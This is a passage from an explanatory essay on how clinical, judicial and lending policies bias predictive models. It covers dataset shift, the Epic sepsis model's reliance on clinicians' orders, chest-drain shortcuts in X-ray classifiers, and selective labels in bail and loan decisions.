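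Policy also affects which outcomes are recorded. Suppose the invented hospital records only deaths on its wards and begins to discharge patients sooner. The same 108 non-asthmatics die, but 30 of them now die at home. The recorded death rate is 7.8%, so a model that correctly predicts 10.8% appears to overestimate the risk. Retraining the model on the new records would make it worse. The hospital could catch the problem by tracking how many patients have unknown outcomes after discharge, but the problem will stay hidden if it counts every discharged patient as a survivor.

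Sometimes the data leave out a whole group of people. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that screens patients for meningitis. Some people without meningitis take beta blockers, which lower blood pressure, but rarely come to the hospital because a local clinic treats them. Their absence creates an association in the hospital's records between beta blockers and meningitis, which could disappear if the clinic closed. In an extreme form of this problem, called selective labels, a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved.

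### When the results of an action seem to change

In all these examples, the chance of each outcome given the features and the action, p(*y* | *x*, *a*), stayed the same when the policy changed. With an unmeasured confounder, it changes too. In the earlier example of 1,000 non-asthmatics, the records did not show which cases were mild and which were severe. Doctors sent only the severe cases to intensive care, so a model with the action as an input learned that non-asthmatics in intensive care have a 10% risk.

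Now the hospital opens more beds and admits all 1,000 patients. Intensive care works exactly as before, so 10% of the 500 severe cases and 2% of the 500 mild ones die, 60 patients in all. The death rate in intensive care falls to 6% because its patients are now healthier on average, though someone who looked only at the records might conclude that the staff had improved.

The model had also learned that admission does not change the risk for non-asthmatics, but admitting all of them halves their risk, from 12% to 6%.

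The kinds of shift differ in how they affect a model and in how early a user can notice them:

| Change | Calibration | Ranking | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept shift: people act differently on the same cases | Fails where the policy changed and the action has an effect | Holds if risks move together, but can reverse | Once outcomes arrive |
| Covariate shift: earlier actions alter later inputs | Holds if the model is right for every kind of case | AUC can rise or fall | In the inputs |
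| Clinical presence shift: staff measure different things | Usually fails, because a missing test means something new | Can get worse | In the inputs, but the damage shows only in outcomes |
| Change in which outcomes or cases reach the records | Can look wrong when it is right, or the reverse | Measured AUC can mislead in either direction | In the share of cases with a known outcome, if anyone tracks it |
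| Unmeasured confounder: each action now goes to a different mix of cases | Fails even with the action as an input | Can hold or fail, and comparisons between actions are unreliable | Once outcomes arrive |

### Marking the mechanisms that may change

A developer often has to finish a model before knowing which policies its users will follow. Causal graphs can help identify in advance which associations may change. Such a graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) uses selection diagrams, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced in 2011. These are causal graphs with extra nodes, called selection variables, that point to the variables whose mechanisms may differ from one place to another.

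Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and also of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, but the records do not show who smokes. Aspirin should affect pain in the same way at every hospital, whereas prescribing habits vary. The selection variable *S* therefore points to aspirin, and one path in the graph runs

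S → aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer

A prediction is stable if it does not depend on *S*. When two arrows meet at a variable, as they do at aspirin, the path carries no association unless the prediction uses that variable's value, which is called conditioning on it. The model conditions on aspirin use. Given that a patient uses aspirin, the chance that the patient smokes therefore depends on the hospital's prescribing habits, and so does the chance of lung cancer.

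Suppose, for example, that a fifth of patients smoke, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer. If a hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, 7% of its aspirin users have lung cancer. If another hospital gives aspirin to 30% of all patients regardless of smoking, 2.8% of its aspirin users have it. A model trained at the first hospital would greatly overestimate the risk for aspirin users at the second, even though the disease, the drug and the patients are the same.

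Dropping aspirin from the inputs does not solve the problem, because aspirin also affects chest pain, and the absence of pain is less informative in a hospital where many patients take aspirin. If a developer removes every unstable input, none remain, and the model can only predict the average risk for everyone. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose an estimator that keeps the effect of aspirin on pain and discards the information about who gets prescribed it.

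The pneumonia study has a similar graph in Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*. The unstable arrow runs from asthma to intensive care, because it represents the admission policy. They argue that if the records had included intensive care, a model could have made stable predictions from pneumonia, asthma and intensive care together. That is true of their graph, but it depends on there being no unmeasured confounder. If doctors also respond to an unrecorded sign of severity, there is a further path:

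asthma → intensive care ← severity → death

Using intensive care as an input opens this path. The path includes the unstable arrow, so the association between asthma and death would again change with the admission policy.

A drawback of the method is that the developer must know the causes well enough to draw the arrows and must anticipate which mechanisms will vary. A selection variable also doesn't indicate how much a mechanism will change. The same paper finds that a model that avoids unstable associations does better in the worst case, but a model that uses them can do better on average. The choice between them therefore depends on how large a policy change the developer fears.

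### Policy changes from outside

A policy can change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a new drug or law, or because people respond to the model's predictions. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call these exogenous and endogenous shifts. Either can be a covariate shift or a concept shift. A new drug also changes outcomes in hospitals that do not use the model, so comparing with those hospitals can help to separate exogenous from endogenous shifts.

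The "zombie predictions" that Koepke and Robinson describe arise from an outside change, bail reform. Suppose that text-message reminders cut the share of missed court dates in one group of released defendants from 20% to 15%, while a risk tool still predicts 20%. If the reminders reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, the tool still ranks defendants correctly. But a judge who detains people with a predicted risk above 18% will detain the whole group, even though its actual risk on release is now 15%. Detained defendants have no chance to turn up voluntarily, so their cases will provide no evidence of the mistake.

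*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted a death rate of 5.6%, about a third higher than the actual 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, nearly three times the actual 2.8%. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

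The model did not change, so its average prediction can only have risen because the patients' recorded features changed. They were older, for example, and more had recently had a heart attack. The original researchers suggest that surgeons may have become more willing to operate because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. If so, better care caused both a covariate shift and a concept shift. Every patient in the data had an operation, so adding surgery as an input could not have prevented the drift. Surgeons may also have become better at choosing patients who were fitter than their records indicated, which would be indistinguishable in these figures from safer operations.

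More flexible algorithms do not avoid the problem. Van Calster and colleagues also cite a study of US veterans' hospitals, in which researchers used admissions from 2003 to build logistic regression, random forest, neural network and other models of kidney injury, then tracked the models' performance until 2012. All of them increasingly overestimated the risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while their AUCs stayed around 0.75. Patients' ages, illnesses and medications changed over the same period, so treatment may explain only part of the drift.

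Covid-19 provides a clearer test, because corticosteroids became standard treatment within a few months. The 4C Mortality Score, developed in Britain during the first wave, uses information available on arrival at hospital to predict a patient's risk of death. *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* (Valderrama-Beltrán, Cuervo-Rojas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 7,973 patients from seven Colombian hospitals and compared the periods before and after steroids entered routine care in July 2020. The score was better calibrated in the earlier period. Afterwards it overestimated deaths, especially among high-risk patients, but it ranked patients by risk about as well as before.

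In Britain, however, the same score did not start to overestimate deaths. Knight, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19*, tested it on 76,588 patients from the second wave, 54% of whom received steroids. Calibration remained stable, with slightly more deaths than predicted, if anything. One explanation is that the effect of steroids was too small to detect. If steroids lowered a patient's risk by three percentage points, giving them to 54% of patients would lower the average by only 1.6 points, and somewhat sicker patients or busier hospitals could offset that. The national average also masked regional differences, with the odds of death about 50% higher than predicted in one region and about 14% lower in another.

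A smaller analysis from Barcelona is closer to the Colombian result. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* followed 1,618 patients over three waves. The average predicted risk rose from 18.1% to 23.5%, so later patients looked sicker on arrival, but the death rate stayed at about 20%. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.79, a difference that could be due to chance. Better care could explain why the death rate did not rise with predicted risk, but the virus and the patients had also changed, and only 71 patients died in the third wave.

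In most of these cases, the ranking held up much better than the calibration. Van Calster and colleagues say this is typical when a model moves to a new time or place. Yet researchers report calibration less often than ranking. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* cites a review of models for liver metastases from bowel cancer, in which nearly all the models had a reported measure of discrimination (ranking) and fewer than half had one of calibration.

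Drift of this kind can also help estimate the effect of a new treatment. A model built before the treatment was introduced still estimates what would have happened under the old treatment, so its predictions can be compared with the actual outcomes. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) sets out the conditions for doing this. In Colombia, for example, the gap between predictions and outcomes would measure the effect of steroids only if the score had been accurate for these patients without steroids and nothing else that affected survival had changed.

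The usual response to drift is to recalibrate the model on recent outcomes. The Colombian team did this with the 4C score, and the number of predicted deaths then matched the number of actual deaths. That is an improvement for planning how many beds a hospital needs. But the new predictions include the benefit of steroids, so a doctor could not safely use them to decide which patients can do without steroids. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) calls a model "counterfactually well calibrated" if its predictions match, in every subgroup, the average outcome that would occur without the treatment. If a hospital recalibrated such a model to its actual outcomes, the predictions would reflect the hospital's current policy.

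## Can a model learn to read the decision makers instead of the cases?

Much of a medical record describes actions by staff, such as ordering tests, giving drugs and fitting devices. Developers use these entries as model inputs because the entries predict outcomes well. Doctors order many tests because they are worried, so a model can score well by detecting that worry, even if it has learned little about the illness. But it cannot detect the worry until someone has acted on it, and a warning would help most before then.

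In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors suspect sepsis in 40 of the 50 and in 100 of the other 950, and they order a blood culture for all 140. A model whose only input is whether someone ordered a culture gives these 140 patients a risk of 29% and everyone else a risk of 1.2%. Both figures match the rates of sepsis in the two groups, so the model is calibrated. With a yes-or-no input like this one, the AUC is the average of the share of sick patients who had a culture ordered and the share of other patients who did not. Here that is (40/50 + 850/950) / 2, or about 0.85.

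An hour earlier, before any orders, the same model gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 1.2%, so its AUC is 0.5. In fact, 5% of them are developing sepsis. Even after the orders, the model rates the ten patients the doctors overlooked among the safest, and those are the patients a hospital mainly wants a warning system to find.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) separates the order for a test, which can express a doctor's judgment, from its result, which describes the patient. It cites a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts survived three years more often than patients with normal counts from tests taken at unusual times. The hour of the test was apparently more informative than the result. The paper also describes how a test order can mislead a model. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test and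 rules the condition out when the result is normal, but the model still rates the patient as high risk because the test was ordered.

The problem differs from data leakage, in which a developer accidentally trains or tests a model on information that would not yet exist when the model makes its prediction, such as a discharge code. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that a doctor's order may already be in the record when the model runs. A check for leakage would not flag such an order.

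### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that makes medical record software, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The first version was a logistic regression that updated the score every 20 minutes and included antibiotics among its inputs. The developers also trained it to predict a doctor's response. Karandeep Singh, a researcher who evaluated the model, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) that they had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work.

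Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the scores from 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 (4.9%). The team treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that staff already suspected sepsis (lactate in the blood can rise when tissues get too little oxygen). In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these signs came before the patient met the formal criteria. Researchers usually evaluate such models on all predictions made before the criteria are met, so their evaluations include many predictions made after doctors had begun to respond.

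The team compared three cut-off points, using the highest score each patient reached before each one. The hospital's alarm went off at a score of 6.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases that set off the alarm | Alarms that were sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

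In the last row, sepsis was about as common among the patients who set off the alarm as among all patients, so choosing patients at random would have worked just as well. Blood cultures made the most difference of the four signs. The AUC was 0.53 for predictions made before the first culture order and 0.61 for those made before fluids.

Part of the drop arises simply because any model has less data early in a stay and has to predict further ahead. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Using each patient's highest score may have lowered the AUC too. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, whereas the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours, so the patients without sepsis probably had more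 scores to take the highest from. That might be why the AUC of Epic's model fell below 0.5.

The study is good evidence that the model gave Michigan's doctors little useful early warning. But the gap between 0.62 and 0.47 does not measure how much of the model's accuracy came from the doctors. Yang and colleagues explain that, in general, cutting off predictions at the first order also changes which predictions count and how common the outcome is among them.

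An Epic spokesperson replied in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (2024) that other organizations had studied the same model with different clinical workflows. Those organizations had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner without an increase in their use. The 44% figure matches a before-and-after study discussed by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). They consider that study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes, and because staff on the alert for sepsis may detect more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases.

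Epic's figures and the Michigan result could both be right. An alarm might speed up treatment that doctors were already considering, without telling them anything new. But Epic had claimed more for the model. Responding to an earlier critical study, the company told TechTarget that clinicians often recognize septic patients themselves, and that the model's purpose was to find "the harder to recognize patients who otherwise might have been missed". The predictions made before anyone acted are the relevant ones for judging whether it does that.

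### The updated model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, which hospitals can retrain on their own records, and a different definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. Two large studies from 2026 ran the same kind of test on it and found much better results.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new model's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. It was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The old model's AUC in the same hospitals was 0.65 to 0.84, even when predictions were counted up to the time patients met the criteria. At a threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases, the new model's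 median warning time before the doctors' first order was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The hospitals in that study were using the model, so its alarms could have prompted some of the orders. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first culture or intravenous antibiotics, but it was 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order. They conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before doctors recognized sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate figure. However, a measure of the model's precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the lactate comparison. Precision depends on how common the outcome is, so sepsis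 was probably more common among those patients, and the two AUCs may describe different groups.

Doctors' decisions still affect the new model, whose inputs include medications and procedures. Epic also advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because early scores vary too much without one. This rule excluded between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases in Wong and colleagues' study. The model gave no reliable warning before sepsis began in those patients, partly because their blood count results weren't available yet.

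The high AUCs also depend on how researchers combine a patient's many scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the new model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalizations. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but averaged 0.62 when they tested, hour by hour, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, which gave their scores little time to rise, so using the highest score inflated the AUC. The same effect may have raised some of Wong and colleagues' figures. Their AUC was highest in the two health systems where half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, although those patients may also have been easier to distinguish from patients with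 sepsis.

Together, the old and new results suggest that a sepsis model need not rely on doctors' suspicions as heavily as Epic's first one seems to have. A hospital cannot tell from a good score over the whole stay whether its own model relies heavily on them. The test on predictions made before the first order gives a much better indication, though the hospital should also check how often the alarm would be wrong. In Tuttle and colleagues' hour-by-hour analysis, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

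### Predicting from the hospital bill

Yang and colleagues, who collected no new data, take their broadest evidence from Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, who tested how well a model could predict outcomes from a record of what staff did but not what they found. They used billing data from 42.9 million hospitalizations at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The bill for a heart attack patient might list a chest X-ray, two troponin tests (which detect heart damage) and an aspirin tablet, but no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The model also had basic facts such as the patient's age, insurance and route of admission.

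The researchers trained neural networks on the charges from the first calendar day and compared them with published models that used full medical records from the first 24 hours:

| Outcome | AUC from first-day charges | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of at least a week | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The billing models were at a disadvantage, since a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of charges. They also used a small fraction of the computing time. Even so, calling the result for deaths "close" is generous, because an AUC of 0.89 means the model ranks 11 in 100 pairs of patients wrongly, compared with 5 in 100 for an AUC of 0.95. The patients also differed, since the full-record models came from two particular hospitals.

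The comparison shows that staff activity is enough to predict these outcomes fairly well. It does not show that the full-record models relied on that activity, because vital signs and test results alone might predict the outcomes equally well. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues seem right to draw the more limited conclusion that developers should have to beat the billing model before claiming that their own model can guide doctors' decisions about individual patients.

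A further experiment suggests that the meaning of an order depends on the patient. A billing model trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the model trained on everyone, perhaps because an order that is routine for one condition is a sign of worry in another. This is also a reason to expect worse predictions when a model moves to a hospital with different habits, or when a hospital changes its own habits, causing a clinical presence shift.

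### Chest drains

A medical image can show treatment that a doctor has already given. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a drain, that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray. Since the drain usually follows the diagnosis, a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Developers cannot fix this by deleting a column, as they could with tabular data, because the drain is part of the image.

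In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained classifiers on up to 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. They then tested the classifiers separately on 300 images of collapsed lungs with drains and 300 without drains. Each test also included 300 images with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. The study followed up work by Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on images from the US National Institutes of Health.

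| Study | Training images | Test images | AUC with drains | AUC without drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH | NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | NIH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

More training data improved the classifiers but did not remove the gap. On CheXpert, the gap was 0.10 with 4,000 training images and 0.08 with 24,000. The classifiers did worst on patients with an untreated collapsed lung, who most need a quick diagnosis.

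The gap alone does not prove that the classifiers used the drain, because doctors may insert drains mainly for large collapses, which are easier to see anyway. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from an attempt to remove the dependence. A clinician warned an AI coding agent about the drains and asked it to build a classifier that did not depend on them. The NIH training images had no drain labels, so the agent first trained a drain detector on a small labelled set. It then balanced the training images across the four combinations of drain and collapsed lung, and penalized the classifier for retaining information about whether a drain was present.

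The partial correlation between the classifier's output and drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that occurred on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. On images without drains, the AUC rose in all five test collections, from 0.82 to 0.86 in one and from 0.70 to 0.90 in another. The agent also added two standard techniques against overfitting, and the second gain is so large that they probably contributed to it. As with the asthma rule, however, someone had to recognize the problem before anyone could fix it.

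The dependence is also hard to measure. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They fitted simple classifiers to 17 successive points in its image network to see where information about a collapsed lung appeared. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. That gap of 0.028 is smaller than those in the table, but the test was different because many of the images without a collapsed lung also had drains. If every image in a group shows a drain, a classifier that responds to drains gains no advantage within that group, however much it relies on them.

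The researchers did find signs of the shortcut. The classifiers' confidence on images with and without drains diverged only in the last few layers, where, in earlier experiments, networks had picked up localized objects. The final classifier was also overconfident. But the drain labels came partly from another model, and when the researchers inspected five of the images, they found drains in three that were labeled as having none.

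### When doctors' actions are useful evidence

One defence of these models is that doctors' actions carry information. An order may be the only trace in the record of something a doctor noticed but did not write down, and discarding it would make many predictions worse. Ignoring the pattern of testing also does not necessarily make a model more robust, as Jeanselme and colleagues found for weekend admissions.

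The defence works when someone wants to know what will happen if the doctors carry on as usual. A hospital manager planning beds and staff does not need to know about sepsis before the doctors do. In the invented example, the model's predictions after the orders add up to exactly 50 cases, and the manager needs only that total. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend this kind of model for staffing, logistics and estimates for whole groups of patients. The forecasts remain accurate only while ordering habits stay the same, so the hospital would have to keep checking them.

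Late confirmation is another reasonable use. A hospital might want to count its sepsis cases, or check that patients whom staff have begun to treat receive the rest of their treatment. The old Epic model's AUC of 0.87 over the whole stay is relevant to these uses. But a doctor who wants help with patients already suspected of having sepsis needs a model that can distinguish those who have it from those who don't. The invented model gives all 140 patients with a culture order the same 29% risk, so its AUC among them is 0.5. A developer who proposes using a model to help with suspected patients should report its AUC among them.

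This defence fails for early warning, because the information does not exist yet. Yang and colleagues add that the gap may be widest where staff are too few or too inexperienced to recognize the illness, which are the places that need the most help. An early warning model might still use doctors' actions from earlier in the stay or for other illnesses, but its developers have to show that it is accurate before anyone has responded to the illness in question.

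An order marks that moment only approximately. A worried nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure more often before anyone orders a test, so a model can detect suspicion from the measurements even if orders aren't among its inputs. Some hospitals also order lactate tests routinely, even when nobody suspects anything. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several markers.

They also propose a stricter test for developers who claim that a model recognizes deterioration before the staff do. Independent reviewers would read each patient's record as it stood at successive times, without knowing what happened later, and judge whether the patient was already departing from the expected course. Suppose the reviewers see no departure at 06:00, see one at 10:00, and the doctors order a scan at 16:00. An alarm at 12:00 would count as recognizing the problem four hours before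 the doctors acted. An alarm at 05:00 would count as predicting a later problem. If the alarm came at 08:00, it would be unclear whether the departure had already begun. The method requires a lot of expert time, but it does not use the doctors' response to decide when the patient became ill.

The sepsis studies do depend on that response. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated therefore appears in the data as not having sepsis, and the evaluation counts a low score for that patient as correct and an alarm as false.

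## What if outcomes are recorded only for the cases that were selected?

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. When labels are selective, some cases have no recorded outcome. A court observes missed hearings only among the defendants it released, just as the lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved. By contrast, when a hospital overlooks a case of sepsis, the patient still has a recorded outcome, but it is wrong. With selective labels, the policy determines which cases have labels as well as what those labels are.

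Suppose 1,000 loan applicants look the same on paper. A loan officer meets them all, approves the 500 who make a good impression and refuses the rest. Of the approved applicants, 25 (5%) default. Of the refused applicants, 125 (25%) would have defaulted. The lender has outcomes only for the approved applicants, so a model trained on them predicts a 5% risk for any applicant with the same details. If the lender replaces the officer with the model and approves everyone whose predicted risk is below 10%, it will approve all 1,000 applicants, and 150 (15%) will default.

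As in the pneumonia project, an ordinary test set would not reveal the error, because the officer selected the test cases too. The 5% is correct as long as the officer keeps interviewing people and the model scores only those who pass. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that the predictions of a model trained on selected outcomes apply to people whom a human has already judged. Here, the model estimates how often people who pass the officer's interview default.

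The officer's impression is an unmeasured confounder. A lender that decided only on recorded features would not have this problem, but a strict written rule leaves no recorded outcomes for the people it excludes. LendingClub, a US online lender whose records Mansouri (2026) analysed in *Hidden Tails*, issued no loans in 2012 to applicants with credit scores below 660. In New Hampshire, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Positivity fails for these people, so any prediction of how they would have behaved is an extrapolation from people who received loans or were released.

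### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Courts use risk tools to predict whether a released defendant would miss a hearing or commit a new crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains that these outcomes can't be observed for defendants who are detained. But judges differ in how many people they release, and many courts assign cases to them more or less at random. A lenient judge's records therefore include outcomes for the kind of defendant a strict judge would have jailed.

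*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) used this variation in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar cases. The researcher takes the defendants the lenient judge released and has the model "detain" the riskiest of them until the release rate matches the strict judge's.

| | Released | Missed a hearing |
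|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 120 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 90 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 100 the model rates riskiest | 800 | 70 |

In this invented example, the strict judge prevented 30 missed hearings by jailing 100 more people, and the model would have prevented 50. The model selects only from people whose outcomes the court knows, so nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. The comparison is therefore valid even if judges respond to things missing from the records, such as a defendant's manner in court.

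The method requires the two sets of cases to be alike, which is why random assignment matters. It can also test a model only as a stricter version of a lenient judge, one that jails more people in addition to those the judge jailed. The 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail in every test, so the model's results benefit from whatever that judge noticed about them, even though a model working alone might have released some of them.

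Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Some of their evidence uses only recorded outcomes. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a court date. The best-known results come from a policy simulation, in which letting the algorithm decide could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no more crime. ("Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider.) Violent crime also fell in the simulations, and the researchers found that the algorithm could achieve the same gains while reducing racial disparities.

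The simulated gains are less certain than the contraction results. A rule that keeps the number of people jailed the same but changes who they are must release some people whom the judges detained, so the simulated gains depend on an estimate of how those people would have behaved. If the judges had good but unrecorded reasons for detaining them, the true gains are smaller. The finding that judges release many people who are plainly high-risk does not depend on that estimate.

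Differences between judges can also help to estimate the average risk of all defendants. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 10%, 12% and 14% among those released, a straight line through these points gives 16% for a judge who releases everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the random assignment of New York judges to correct for the missing outcomes. They report that this made predictions more accurate and let them remove discrimination, which they define as different treatment of people who would behave the same way if released. Extending such a line beyond the most lenient judges is a guess, though, and that part of the line covers the defendants whom hardly any judge releases.

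Where judges agree, there is no variation to use. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating their agreement as evidence. If experts would consistently refuse a certain kind of case, the researcher fills in the bad outcome and trains the model on it. That seems reasonable for the murder suspects, but if the experts share a prejudice, the filled-in outcomes will reflect it. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five ways of filling in missing outcomes and finds that changing the method altered the predictions more than changing the type of model did.

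### Refused loan applicants

Lenders have long tried to infer whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice they call reject inference. In a simple version, the lender trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to label each refused applicant as a future good or bad payer, and retrains on everyone. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, this makes the predictions worse. The first model predicts a 5% risk of default for each refused applicant, so the lender labels all 500 as good payers. The new training data then contain 25 defaults among 1,000 people, and the retrained model predicts a 2.5% risk.

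In another version, called parcelling, the lender assumes that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with the same score. If it assumes they are twice as risky, it labels 50 of them as defaulters and the new prediction is 7.5%. To reach the correct 15%, it would have to know that they are five times as risky, which is what it's trying to find out.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could check whether such methods work because their records of small consumer loans included a sample that the lender had approved at random. This let them test models on borrowers who represented all applicants. Most earlier studies had tested reject inference on customers whom the lender had chosen, and Kozodoi and colleagues show that these tests give misleading results.

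They also developed a more cautious form of reject inference, which labels only some of the refused applicants and uses separate models for labelling and final scoring. This method outperformed the alternatives, but they describe the potential of reject inference as modest. By one of their estimates, it recovered between 22% and 36% of the loss caused by the bias. Trying to remove all the bias made predictions less accurate, because the corrections added noise. If the lender's past decisions depended only on recorded features, a model such as logistic regression may need no correction.

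The second method from Kozodoi and colleagues improves how the model is evaluated. It starts from a prior belief about how often refused applicants would default, repeatedly draws random outcomes for them based on that belief, and averages the model's performance over approved and refused applicants together. Suppose the lender in the example believes that 20% of refused applicants would default. The estimated default rate for all applicants is then 12.5%, which is too low but much closer to the true 15% than the 5% in the lender's own records. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that using this method to decide what share of applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%, a larger gain than from their first method. This makes sense because a lender that underestimates the risk of the people it has been refusing will accept too many of them. However, the method's accuracy depends on the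 accuracy of the prior belief.

A lender can also get the missing information by approving some refused applicants at random and accepting the losses. If it approved 100 of the 500, about 25 would default, and the 95% confidence interval for the group's default risk would run from about 17% to 33%, which is wide but excludes 5%. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, proves that, when applicants' features are ignored, the best policy is to accept generously at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) applies the same idea to job applications, where a firm learns about the quality only of the people it interviews. Courts and hospitals have much less freedom to experiment this way, because a mistaken release or a missed treatment can lead to a death.

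### How wrong could the hidden outcomes be?

When nobody can collect the missing outcomes, an evaluator can at least calculate how much they could matter. Mansouri gives an extreme example in which a quarter of all cases have a recorded outcome, half of them 0 and half of them 1. One model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, so each is wrong on half of the recorded cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first model is wrong on 12.5% of all cases and the second on 87.5%. If every hidden outcome is 1, the two error rates are swapped. The recorded outcomes are the same either way, so recording more outcomes for selected cases would not help to choose between the models.

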